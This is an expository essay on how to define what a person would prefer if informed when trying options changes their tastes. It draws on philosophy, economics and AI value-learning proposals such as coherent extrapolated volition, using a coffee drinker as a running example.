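# Defining What Someone Would Prefer if Informed, When Trying Things Changes Their Tastes

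## Why asking what someone would prefer if informed gets harder when trying changes taste

An informed preference is what a person would prefer if they knew more about the options in some specified way. Economists use the idea to measure welfare, and philosophers use it to explain what makes a life go well for the person living it. More recently, AI researchers have taken it up because they need to define what a system should aim at when it acts for someone. People often choose without knowing much about their options, so a helper who copied their choices would repeat their mistakes.

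People can know many options well only by trying them, though, and trying them can change the tastes they would have used to judge them. To take a mild example, suppose a woman has drunk three cups of coffee in her life and disliked all of them. After twenty more she would like it, and she would go on liking it for decades. She wonders whether she "really" prefers to drink coffee.

In an essay for the online forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author imagine an easier case, in which someone wants to drink from a glass on the table because he thinks it holds water, when it actually holds bleach. Telling him that one fact is enough to make him put the glass down. He still wants water, so his tastes haven't changed. The woman with the coffee already knows what is in her cup. She may lack other facts, such as the price or the effect on her sleep, but even if a friend told her all of them, she would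 still wince at the next mouthful.

Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* (2023) separates these cases by distinguishing derived from fundamental changes in preference. In a derived change, new information redirects a preference the person already had. For example, someone offered one of two lottery tickets has no reason to favour either until they learn that the left-hand ticket is the winner. They then prefer that ticket because they already wanted to win. In a fundamental change, the liking on which other preferences rest itself changes. Twenty cups of coffee might cause a fundamental change, or they might only uncover a liking the woman had from the start, and it is hard to tell which.

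Strohmaier and Messerli take a preference to be a mental state that compares two alternatives and, when circumstances allow, causes a choice between them. Many economists have instead used the theory of revealed preference, in which saying that a woman strictly prefers tea to coffee means only that she never picks coffee when she could have tea. That definition fits informed preferences awkwardly, since they mostly concern choices nobody has made.

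Claims about what someone would prefer if informed are counterfactuals, which describe what would be true if something were different, in this case if the person knew more. The idealization is the specified change (more facts, more experience, better reasoning) that turns the actual person into the imagined one whose preferences count. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist Harsanyi sets out the basic vocabulary. A person's actual preferences are the ones their choices and statements indicate. Their informed preferences are the ones they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Where the two differ, the actual preference is mistaken. Harsanyi's example is Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he falsely believes it works better than A. Ron's informed preference is for A. Harsanyi admits that an informed preference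 is a theoretical construct that nobody can observe directly.

### Why observed choices are not enough

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their behaviour and statements and acts on the result. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe how such systems usually work. The designer assumes that a person's choices approximately maximize some reward function, a rule giving a number to each outcome, and the system then looks for the function that best explains the choices. The commonest model allows for error by making better options more likely without making them certain:

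P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that the person makes choice c, E[U(c)] is the expected utility of that choice, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the better option.

Suppose a woman chooses tea on 95 mornings out of 100 and coffee on the other five. With β set at 1, the model rates tea about 2.9 units above coffee, which is the natural logarithm of 95/5. This number summarizes her habit quite well, but it doesn't depend on how much she knew when she formed the habit. It would be the same whether she had spent years comparing the two drinks or had given coffee a few half-hearted chances and gone back to tea.

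People also form habits on little evidence. Harsanyi explains unreasoned preferences by what psychologists call the Law of Effect, in which behaviour that satisfies grows stronger and behaviour that frustrates grows weaker. People therefore come to prefer whatever happened to work, usually after "a very limited sampling" of the alternatives. His example is someone who has enjoyed a cup of coffee every morning for years. She has good reason to keep drinking it, but she cannot conclude that it is the best morning drink for her, because she has never compared it with most of the others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related point about the standard models when they note that people satisfice, meaning they settle for an option that is good enough and stop looking.

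Harsanyi doubts that this does much harm with drinks, because a slightly better one would add little to anybody's life and firm habits spare people a good deal of indecision. That seems right about drinks, but it is less reassuring for a value learner that helps people choose work, friends or a place to live. Settling early can do far more harm in those choices, and the system's own suggestions affect what people go on to try.

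One fix is to correct the person's beliefs. Commenting on crazy88's essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that an accurate model of the man with the glass will predict that he drinks the bleach, although we want the AI to hand him water. Yudkowsky proposed separating the man's values from his factual beliefs, replacing those beliefs with the AI's better knowledge, and running the model of his decision again. This solves the bleach case neatly but helps less with the coffee, because the woman avoids it mainly because of her tastes, which the procedure leaves unchanged. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call informed preferences a partial solution for this sort of reason. The approach suits people who are only learning about the world or their own desires, but it gives no method for helping someone whose values themselves have changed.

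### From Sidgwick to Railton

Philosophers had been working on the same question for about a century before anyone put it to a machine. On a full-information account, a person's good is whatever they would want, or want themselves to want, if fully informed. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the inspiration to John Stuart Mill, who proposed to rank two pleasures by asking people thoroughly acquainted with both. The main later statements differ in how the informing happens:

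- Henry Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* (1874) considers the idea that a man's good on the whole is what he "would now desire" if he foresaw all the consequences of his options accurately and realized them adequately in imagination.
- Richard Brandt (1979) counts a desire as rational if it would survive, or arise from, repeated and vivid confrontation with the relevant information.
- Harsanyi identifies a person's true interests with the preferences they would have if they possessed all the relevant information and made full use of it.
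- Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, asks what a fully informed version of the person would want the actual person to want.

Sidgwick's passage in *Methods of Ethics* responds to the worry that conduct changes desire. Some ways of living teach people to want a lesser good more than a greater one, and a man may live and die as a contented pig "when he might have been something better". If his later satisfaction settled the matter, the pig's life would count as good for him. The proposed definition avoids this by relying on what he would prefer now, with the consequences laid out in advance. But this requires a lot of imagination, since the woman who hates coffee would have to imagine adequately what it is like to enjoy it.

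Brandt's version is more of a procedure, which he misleadingly called "cognitive psychotherapy". In *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Sennett explains that Brandt took from actual therapies only the parts that work through facts and logic. He excluded the therapist's prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced moods, since any of these could bring in values from outside. Twenty cups of coffee are hard to classify under this rule, because each cup provides evidence about the taste but also trains the drinker a little, with caffeine as a reward.

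Harsanyi deals with changing preferences by counting only those a person has now, or would have now if informed, and not past or future ones. Yet he describes how people come to value for its own sake something they first took up as a means. An engineering student, for example, learns mathematics because engineers need it, gets to know it better, and ends up fascinated by it. We can use Harsanyi's rule to assess the student's interests before the change and again after it, but the rule provides no third standpoint for judging whether the change was good.

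Railton changed the question to address a different difficulty, which is that a fully informed person has different needs from the rest of us. As crazy88 and the co-author point out, someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the times, but the informed version of that person already knows them and has no wish to look. If what the informed self wanted for itself determined what was good for the actual person, finding things out would never be good for anybody. So Railton takes an actual person, A, and imagines A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of A's constitution, circumstances and history. He then asks what A+ would want to want once back in A's position. This makes A+ a kind of counsellor, a role that Norlin (1995), reviewing a critique by the philosopher Connie Rosati, calls the "Ideal Advisor".

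Railton illustrates this with Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make it worse and that clear fluids would help. He would therefore want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even though Lonnie finds them distasteful. The case is closer to the bleach than to the coffee, because medical facts almost entirely determine what Lonnie-Plus would want. But Railton also counts Lonnie's "ability to acquire certain new tastes" among the relevant facts. This helps with the coffee question, because an adviser who knows that the woman would come to like coffee can take that into account when advising her as she is now.

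Railton concedes in a footnote that the informed adviser, A+, may be psychologically unable to set aside his own desires, and that giving a person all this information may disturb the psychology we meant to consult. He treats this as a measurement problem, like a survey question influencing the opinion it is meant to measure, and calls for a "perturbation theory" to correct for it. Such a correction assumes that there is an undisturbed quantity to recover. There plausibly is one in Lonnie's case, but in the coffee case it is much less clear that there is any fact about how the woman, her palate unchanged, would rate a pleasure that depends on the change. In a second footnote, Railton considers building up A+ one belief at a time, and allows that this works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the final result. He also sets aside the way interests evolve over time. Other philosophers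 have raised further objections to full-information accounts since the 1980s, and *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) added another.

### One event that does two things

Sobel gives the clearest reason for idealizing preferences. Someone who has never tasted pineapple might feel no desire for it but love it on trying it. Their indifference is a poor guide to what would benefit them because it does not respond to what pineapple is really like. Sobel's model of a good procedure is a careful ice cream tasting, in which the tasters cleanse their palates between flavours, come to each one equally hungry, and vary the order. These precautions work because a spoonful of vanilla does not lastingly change the taster's preferences. Drinking twenty cups of coffee can change how much someone likes coffee, and cleansing the palate does not reverse that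 change.

We can describe a judge by what she knows (K) and what she likes (T). The idealization was meant to improve her knowledge and leave her otherwise the same, taking her from (K, T) to (K+, T). Reading the label on the bleach does this. Drinking the coffee improves her knowledge but also changes her tastes, taking her from (K, T) to (K+, T′). When she then says that she prefers coffee, her verdict may carry weight because of what she has learned, or it may merely reflect what drinking the coffee has done to her.

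Someone can tell her in advance that she will come to like coffee, and she may believe it. But then her question changes from whether she prefers coffee to whether she wants to become a person who does. She might say yes because her friends meet in cafés, or be indifferent because she has never missed it. Either answer deserves some respect, but we still don't know how much authority it should have over her later self, who would enjoy a cup every morning for forty years.

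Changes in taste for food are mild compared with what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* follows Paul's definition: such an experience teaches a person what it is like, which they could not have learned without it, and also changes them personally, for instance in their core preferences or life goals. Paul's standard example is having a child. A first taste of Vegemite, the encyclopedia suggests, probably only teaches a person what it is like. The woman's twenty cups do slightly more, since they also change one small taste, but not her life goals. There need not be a sharp boundary between minor and transformative experiences. In the encyclopedia's account of love, no single coffee or dinner with a new acquaintance transforms anybody, but after some decades the person knows and wants things they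 could not have imagined at the start. Some philosophers argue that people can learn a fair amount about such experiences beforehand, from similar experiences or a good imagination. If they are right, the knowledge problem is smaller, but the experiences still change people's tastes.

### The choices a definition has to make

Defining the woman's informed preference requires answering several questions, and the early answers affect what is left to decide.

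1. What kind of change do the twenty cups bring about? They may reveal a liking she already had, or they may produce one.
2. Should the idealization correct her beliefs and hold her tastes fixed? This keeps the judge the same, but it is a judge who has never enjoyed coffee.
3. If the imagined woman is to try the options instead, how can she try all of them without the first spoiling her for the rest?
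4. Whose evaluation counts when the life with coffee and the life without it each bring their own tastes?
5. How much weight should her earlier self and her later self have when they disagree?
6. Does it matter whether she wants to become a coffee drinker? This is a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have.
7. What could count as evidence about a taste that she does not yet have?

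The designer of a value learner must then write the chosen standard down as an objective. The designer must also decide which experiences the system may offer people, given that an offer can change the tastes they later use to judge it.

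## Telling a discovered taste from an acquired one

If the woman who came to like coffee had a taste for it all along, she was wrong about her tastes when she turned it down, and her informed preference corrects that mistake. If drinking the twenty cups gave her the taste, she was right about her tastes at the time.

Chapman and Gneezy (2024), in *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*, ask why people sometimes keep doing something after the payments for it stop. One possible reason is taste discovery, which Chapman and Gneezy call preference discovery. For example, someone who has always refused raw fish tries sushi because friends rave about it, and finds it delicious at the first bite. One try can be enough, so payments meant to prompt discovery should reward trying different things. Chapman and Gneezy suggest paying people to try ten forms of exercise instead of paying them to keep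 going to the gym.

An acquired taste takes longer. It is a new liking for something for its own sake, and it grows with repeated exposure, often against an initial dislike. Chapman and Gneezy describe three mechanisms that can produce one, and all of them could work on a coffee drinker:

- Mere exposure makes people feel more positive about whatever they meet often, which may be why they tend to prefer familiar music.
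- Habituation weakens a response through repetition. People stop noticing a strong smell after several minutes, and in the same way the bitterness of coffee may come to bother the woman less.
- Conditioning makes a taste pleasant because something pleasant keeps following it, such as the effect of caffeine.

Habituation doesn't fit neatly on this list. If she liked the aroma from the start but the bitterness masked it, then getting used to the bitterness seems to reveal an existing liking as much as it creates a new one.

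People can also keep drinking coffee without coming to like it. A man may drink it because he has learned that it wakes him up, which he always wanted. Chapman and Gneezy call this acquired instrumental behaviour. Or he may drink it out of habit. Psychologists use "habit" for a response that a familiar setting triggers automatically, as when a student cycles home after class on an evening when she has dinner plans elsewhere. Economists also use the word for an activity that past practice has made easier. After a few visits to a gym, people know where to park and when the pool is crowded, so the next visit takes less effort even if they enjoy swimming no more than before.

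A parent who wants a child to eat vegetables can offer one bite of each, which may help the child discover a taste for some of them. Repeatedly serving the vegetable the child dislikes least may help the child acquire a taste for it, and putting vegetables on the table every evening may just make eating them a habit.

### The magic button and the self-deceived drinker

Chapman and Gneezy propose a thought experiment to tell a real liking from instrumental behaviour. Suppose a coffee drinker has a magic button that delivers the outcome of drinking coffee without the drinking. If she presses it and skips the coffee, she was after the alertness or her friends' approval. If she still wants the cup, she likes coffee. Drinking good decaffeinated coffee with nobody watching is a practical version of this test.

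Her choice about the button shows whether she now likes coffee for itself, but not whether she would have liked it before the first cup. She would not press the button whether she had discovered her liking for coffee or acquired it.

She might also be mistaken about liking it at all. Many acquired tastes begin with pretending. For example, a student who wants to fit in drinks coffee as if he liked it and hopes that he will come to like it. Chapman and Gneezy, drawing on the philosopher Kevin Melchionne's work on acquired taste, point out that such people may deceive themselves into believing they like the drink when they don't, which makes the acquired taste inauthentic. The encyclopedia entry *Acquired Taste* adds that authenticity depends partly on why the person took up the taste, such as whether they were going along with a fashion or deliberately trying to like something.

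Self-deception makes evidence of a person's tastes harder to interpret. A self-deceived drinker orders coffee, praises it sincerely and may well drink decaf alone in her kitchen, because she is trying to convince herself as well as others. Leaving the cup half full might show that she doesn't enjoy it.

The tastes people had before all this effort may be no more real than the ones they acquired through it. Arielli (2016) warns against using a "true self" with genuine, unchanging tastes as the standard. Personal history, education and biology shape our tastes in ways we don't always notice, including tastes we never tried to acquire. A woman who grew up with tea probably likes it because of years of exposure in her parents' house. If exposure is a reason to discount the taste for coffee, it should also be a reason to discount the taste for tea.

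### Why some tastes stay undiscovered

Taste discovery would raise few problems if people eventually tried everything. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) tested whether they would, using a small artificial setting in which tastes were fixed but had to be discovered.

In one experiment, 646 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played a shopping game with bread and ten fictional fruits. Bread was always for sale and always worth 65 points. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, which was hidden until the player bought one unit. Before then, the player saw only an estimate, which the software made by adding a random error to the true value of up to 25 points in either direction, or up to 49 for some players. Players could buy three or six units a round, depending on their group, and played for ten or twenty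 rounds. Some fruits had a 50% chance of being for sale in any round, and the others had a 25% chance. Players earned one dollar for every thousand points.

Suppose bread is worth 65 points and a player guesses that a fruit worth 78 is worth only 55. A cautious player buys bread and never discovers the mistake. If the player instead guesses that a fruit worth 60 is worth 90, they buy it, get five points fewer than bread would have given them, and correct the guess at once. People therefore tend to correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. The players' average error was close to zero at the start of the game, but by the twentieth round they undervalued the fruits they had never tried by about 15 points on average.

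Half of the players with twenty rounds tried everything, compared with 16% of those with ten. In the twenty-round game, 58% tried every fruit that was better than bread. About a third had tried all the fruits that looked better than bread but not all those that were better, so the screen showed them no obvious reason to explore further. Three quarters of the players in the twenty-round game tried nothing new in the last five rounds.

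Players were about 11 percentage points more likely to have tried a fruit with a 50% chance of being on sale than one with a 25% chance, so whoever decides what is on sale also influences which tastes stay hidden. Players also tended to miss fruits with low starting guesses and fruits that appeared next to more attractive ones. When their guesses were noisier, they missed more good fruits and tried more poor ones. Players with less to spend or fewer rounds explored less. Most of these patterns follow from the cost of trying things, since a unit spent on an unknown fruit can't be spent on bread.

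The players lost little by it, earning about 95% of what they could have earned in the last round of the longer game with full knowledge of their tastes. Undiscovered tastes don't account for all of the missing 5%, because in 21% of all choices players took the worse of two goods whose values they knew. But the fruits were easy to sample. Delaney and colleagues expect worse results for houses, jobs and partners, where even the smallest useful trial takes up a lot of someone's life. In *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) find a similar pattern in a formal model, where people's choices eventually settle, but not necessarily on what they truly prefer. In the model, impatient and risk-averse people learn less, and expensive goods are more likely to go untried.

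The experiment shows what happens when people discover tastes they already have. It can't show that real tastes are like this, because the software fixed each fruit's value before play began and buying fruit couldn't change it. An informed preference in the game is a ranking of the fruits by their true values. There is no such list of true values for the woman and her coffee, or at least none that anyone can look up.

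### Stigler and Becker's fixed tastes

Even Chapman and Gneezy don't count every slow change as an acquired taste. Novice skiers are often frightened and frustrated, and start to enjoy themselves only once they can ski reasonably well. Chapman and Gneezy class this as discovery, on the grounds that lessons give skiers the skill to find out about a preference they already had. But coffee drinkers and opera-goers might also say that they had to train their palate or ear to find out about a preference they already had.

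Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"), hypothesise that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people. They therefore argue that economists should explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes.

To make this work, Stigler and Becker change what the preferences are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the motive with a familiar pair of drinks. Nobody prefers coffee as such to tea as such: a customer may prefer drinking coffee, while a merchant may prefer stocking it. What people care about is the result they can get with the goods. In Stigler and Becker's model, households produce these results themselves out of goods, time and skill. One such result is music appreciation:

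U = U(M, Z)

M = M(t, S)

Here U is utility, M is the amount of music appreciation a person produces, and Z is everything else she produces and enjoys. She produces M from the time t she spends on music and her stock of musical skill S, which Stigler and Becker call consumption capital. Past appreciation and education both add to S. The function U stays the same throughout her life.

Each unit of appreciation has a price, even though no shop sells it:

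price = wage / MP − A

MP is the extra appreciation that one more hour of listening produces, and A is the value of the time she will save later because listening now builds her skill. Suppose her time is worth $20 an hour. As a beginner she needs four hours to get one unit of appreciation, so, leaving A aside, a unit costs her $80. After some years of concerts she needs only one hour, so a unit costs $20. She consumes more music appreciation because it has become cheaper for her. A matters most to the young, who have many years left to use their skill, and Stigler and Becker infer that people may become less attached to music in old age.

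### One record of choices, two explanations

A small example shows how hard it is to tell this from a real change of taste. Suppose a cup of coffee is worth a × F − 4 to the woman, where F is how much flavour she gets out of the cup, a is how much she cares about each unit of flavour, and 4 is how much the bitterness lowers the cup's value to her. Water is worth 0. A friend pays her to drink ten cups, one each morning. The friend also offers her a free choice between coffee and water before the first cup, after the fourth and after the tenth. She picks water the first two times and coffee the third.

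One explanation is that her taste stays fixed, with a at 1, while practice raises F by half a unit per cup, starting from 1. Another is that she always gets 2 units of flavour from a cup but comes to care more about flavour, so a rises by a quarter of a unit per cup, starting from 0.5.

| Cups so far | Value if her skill grows | Value if her taste changes | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 1 − 4 = −3 | 0.5 × 2 − 4 = −3 | water |
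| 4 | 1 × 3 − 4 = −1 | 1.5 × 2 − 4 = −1 | water |
| 10 | 1 × 6 − 4 = 2 | 3 × 2 − 4 = 2 | coffee |

The two columns would agree after any number of cups, because her choices depend only on the product a × F. Offering her more choices wouldn't distinguish them, nor would finding out exactly how much she would pay for each cup. Habituation also fits the same record, if the flavour was always worth 3 to her and the bitterness subtracted an amount that started at 6 and fell by half a unit after each cup.

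Stigler and Becker don't claim to have refuted the rival explanation. They write that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and ask readers to judge it by how useful it is. They object that an economist can invoke changing tastes whenever an analysis fails, and so explain anything. This objection has some merit. Even Strohmaier and Messerli, who believe that fundamental preferences change, concede that it is all too easy to postulate a change of preference to fit any puzzle.

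But explanations that keep tastes fixed also take some invention. To explain heroin addiction, Stigler and Becker suppose that users want "euphoria", that each dose makes future euphoria harder to produce, and that users cut back on euphoria only a little as its cost rises. Heroin use can then grow while the euphoria shrinks. Strohmaier and Messerli quote the philosopher Richard Bradley's reply that such suppositions may be as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace. They also argue that preferences are states of the nervous system, which heroin disrupts, so it would be surprising if every fundamental preference came through intact. This seems persuasive about heroin, but it helps less with coffee or music, because learning a skill changes the brain too. We would need to know which brain changes create a new liking and which make someone better at tasting or listening.

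### Evidence that can narrow the choice

The speed of the change can help tell the two apart. Mere exposure and habituation need repetition, so someone who likes sushi at the first bite probably had the taste for it already. Sudden dislikes are less informative, because nausea after a new food can put people off its taste for a long time. Gradual change is weaker evidence still, because it is consistent with an acquired taste, a growing skill, or slow discovery if the woman's first few cups came from a bad machine. *Demand*, a handbook chapter on the economics of the arts, gives two theories of why a taste for music grows with exposure: Stigler and Becker's consumption capital, and "learning by consuming", in which listeners gradually find out what they like.

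Her response to a description can help too. If a few words change her choice before she has tasted anything, she probably lacked a fact, as the man with the bleach did. But information can also change tastes. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who loses all interest in social events after receiving a letter about the death of a loved one. The letter gives him no reason to think that parties are worse than he supposed, but it changes what he fundamentally likes. So we have to ask whether the description gave her a reason, given what she already wanted, or merely had an effect on her. If no description changes her choice, this may only mean that words convey flavour badly.

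A break from coffee can test whether the woman's liking depends on continued exposure. Someone who has discovered that she likes sushi should still like it after a year without any, but a liking that rests on habituation or habit can fade. Chapman and Gneezy mention schemes that pay smokers to stop for a while, in the hope that they won't start again once the accumulated effect of past smoking has shrunk. If the woman gives up coffee for a year and then finds it as nasty as she did at first, her liking probably depended on continuing to drink it. If she still enjoys it, the test hasn't shown much, because acquired tastes can last for decades.

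The magic button can rule out caffeine and company as her motives, but it can't settle the dispute with Stigler and Becker, because the test requires separating an activity from its outcome, and in their model appreciation is itself an outcome. A button that delivered all the appreciation without the music would attract most music lovers, and pressing it would hardly show that they don't like music.

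A more promising test would measure her skill separately. A friend could pour three cups, two from the same pot, and ask her to pick the odd one out. Suppose she does no better after ten cups than before the first, although she now likes coffee. That result would count against the skill explanation in the table, which requires her to be getting six times as much flavour from a cup. A defender could answer that she has become better at enjoying coffee but not at telling coffees apart. But if "skill" covers whatever makes her enjoy coffee more, no choice or tasting test could count against the skill explanation. The opposite explanation has the same problem if "change of taste" covers whatever the skill tests fail to explain. At that point, no further evidence about her behaviour can decide between the two. Studies of how far people's evaluations shift with exposure can estimate the total change,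 but they can't divide it between a and F.

### Why the same choices can support opposite advice

A helper would still give different advice under the two explanations in the table. Assume that nothing changes after the tenth cup. If the woman's taste is fixed and her skill grows, the first ten cups leave her 7.5 units worse off in total, but every later cup gives her 2, so she is better off overall from the fourteenth cup on. A well-informed friend would tell her to put up with the bad cups.

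If her taste changes, the friend has to choose a value of a before adding up the value of the cups. Her original value of 0.5 makes every cup worth −3, even the ones she will enjoy at sixty, while her later value of 3 makes every cup worth 2, even the first one, which made her wince. Her earlier and later selves would therefore disagree about whether the ten cups were worth drinking, though neither would be wrong about any fact.

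When the woman discovers a taste she already had, her informed preference is well defined. She keeps the tastes she has and learns what they are, so there is an answer to what she would then choose, though it may be difficult to find. There is also an answer when she gains skill, provided the definition says whether the imagined woman already has the skill or must take into account what learning it requires. When she acquires a new taste, "what she would prefer if informed" doesn't pick out a single preference until someone specifies which tastes the informed woman has.

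The designer of a value learner can overlook this question. A learner that explains all of a person's choices, early and late, by one fixed reward function and a growing stock of experience treats every acquired taste as a skill. Its advice about coffee would probably do no harm. But Stigler and Becker accept the same assumption's implication that someone who takes heroin, having accurately foreseen the consequences, is better off than if others had prevented it.

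## Correcting beliefs while holding tastes fixed

The most cautious way to specify the informed woman's tastes is to keep them as they are today. We replace her false beliefs with true ones, and her informed preference is whatever she would then choose. Because this standard uses only her current tastes, nobody has to choose between the tastes of a woman who dislikes coffee and those of a woman who loves it.

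Holding present tastes fixed also gives a more comfortable answer about heroin than Stigler and Becker's. In the discussion under crazy88's essay, Yudkowsky remarks that an addicted version of himself would think heroin a great idea, and that he doesn't want an AI to count this foreseeable craving as a reason to give him the drug. He wants the future experience to be judged by his present values. But this protects him only until he is addicted, because the craving is then one of his present tastes and the rule holds it fixed too.

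### Running the procedure on a glass of bleach

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for A but his "volition" is for B, because he wanted the diamond and only guessed that it was in A. Yudkowsky later generalizes this in his proposal for the man with the bleach. The procedure is to model the person's decisions, separate his values from his beliefs, correct the beliefs and run the model again.

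A formula from de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, makes it easier to see which parts of a preference the correction can alter:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

V(o) is the total value a person puts on an outcome o, and r(o) is the part he puts on it for its own sake. Each Impact term is the value he expects o to add by making some other outcome x more or less likely. If the absence of x is worth 0 to him, then

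Impact(o, x) = V(x) × [P(x given o) − P(x given not o)]

where P is his own estimate of the probability.

Suppose the man with the glass values relief from thirst at 10 and being poisoned at −1,000. He is certain that drinking from the glass will relieve his thirst and do him no harm, so the drink is worth 10 to him. The AI knows that the glass contains bleach, which won't relieve his thirst and has a 90% chance of poisoning him. If the model of him uses the AI's probabilities but keeps his values, the drink is worth −900 and tap water is still worth 10, so the model predicts that he would choose the tap.

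The woman with the coffee values a cup at −3 for its own sake and a sleepless night at −5. She thinks a morning cup raises her chance of a sleepless night by 60 percentage points, which makes the cup worth −6 in total. If the true figure is 20 points, the corrected value is −4, and she still prefers water. Other facts, such as a long drive that night, might lead her to choose coffee, but she would still dislike drinking it. Correcting the probabilities can change the cup's total value, but it doesn't change the −3.

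De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a helper should act on the corrected figure when a person smokes only because he wrongly believes that smoking hardly affects his health. Yudkowsky thinks that people helping a friend should go no further than the friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too fond of interfering. Yudkowsky would not accept the same excuse from a powerful AI that granted a dangerous wish.

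### Dividing likings from beliefs

The hardest part of the procedure is separating what a person values from what he believes. De Font-Reaulx imagines a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey how economists and AI researchers infer preferences from behaviour. They find the same difficulty in both fields, because many reward functions can explain the same choices. Even more reward functions fit the choices if people can make mistakes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that the same behaviour usually fits many pairings of a reward function with a way of planning, and that favouring the simplest pairing doesn't in general recover what the person wants.

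An AI can infer that Ben made a mistake if it already knows he hates anchovies. Researchers can also watch people do tasks with known goals, infer from their errors how they think the world works, and use this to interpret their behavior elsewhere. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) mentions a method by Gong and Zhang that jointly estimates a person's goals and their beliefs about the consequences of actions.

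None of this settles how an AI should treat the remark "I wouldn't enjoy that". When the woman says it about coffee, she is expressing a taste but also making a prediction. The AI will keep the remark fixed while correcting her beliefs if it classes the remark as a taste, but if it classes the remark as a belief, it may substitute a better forecast and discard her refusal too.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

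Yudkowsky devised the procedure for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), his proposal for what an extremely capable AI should do on behalf of everyone. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, uses pizza to illustrate the requirement of agreement. Nearly everybody would want the AI to stop a rogue machine from turning them into paperclips, but they would still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should leave the toppings alone.

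Only "knew more" corresponds to correcting beliefs. The clause about the people we wished we were lets the AI change the person whose preferences it consults, as another story about Fred shows. Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve. He says he decided this because Steve hurts people, but that is a rationalization, and he actually hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would reduce the hatred in the model of Fred, find that this Fred is horrified by the plan, and conclude that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. Correcting Fred's beliefs about Steve might not have been enough to reach that conclusion. The change is permitted because Fred wishes to be a different sort of person, and the same reasoning might permit changing the tastes of a woman who wished she liked coffee.

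Yudkowsky doesn't expect the extrapolation to give one definite answer. He uses "spread" when several outcomes are likely, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and "muddle" when a person won't want the banana if he gets it but will complain if he doesn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. Where the future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, the AI should keep their options open.

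Spread and distance should also weaken instructions to do something much faster than instructions not to do something. If there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Similarly, an AI that expected the woman to like coffee in most of her possible futures would keep coffee within her reach but not press it on her. Yudkowsky treats these rules as provisional, and later in the essay he downgrades some of them to guesses about what people might choose. He has since favoured letting the different extrapolated selves vote.

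*Position* (2026) argues that AI should serve people's aspirations and not their flaws. It objects that CEV still measures success by what people would want, so it can't start until someone has solved the whole problem of extrapolation. Arbital's account agrees with much of this, describing CEV as far too hard a target for a first attempt at a smarter-than-human AI. Correcting one person's beliefs about drinks is a much smaller task, but it also requires separating values from beliefs, which nobody can do from behaviour alone.

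### Asking without changing the person

An AI that holds someone's tastes fixed has to find out what they are, and at any moment the person isn't thinking about most of them. Someone explaining an idea isn't thinking about music, although he could answer a question about it. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong proposes to define these preferences by the judgements the person would make in response to brief prompts. A prompt might be a friend's question, an email or something on a television in the background. It makes him picture a situation and judge it better or worse than another, though he needn't say so aloud. Each prompt must be the first within a limited period, perhaps a week, so that earlier ones haven't influenced him. Nobody could try every prompt, so the AI would have to estimate most of the reactions.

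One-step hypotheticals are prompts about something the person has never considered, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Armstrong calls them a first tentative step of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). They concern what the person would think on meeting a new problem, not what he would think if he were cleverer.

Even these small steps disturb the person. Armstrong's *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019) imagines a man putting a price on a small violin. His hypothetical answers average about 5.5, but they vary with the time of day and with whether the question includes the (accurate) word "handmade". A real questioner would get one or two answers before the questions changed the man's attitude to the violin, and Armstrong regards any later answers as tainted. A commenter asks whether the early answers are the tainted ones, since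 people's opinions usually improve when they think for longer. A second question may help the man notice what he values about the violin, or it may lead him to settle on a price he didn't already have in mind. The twenty cups of coffee raise the same problem on a larger scale.

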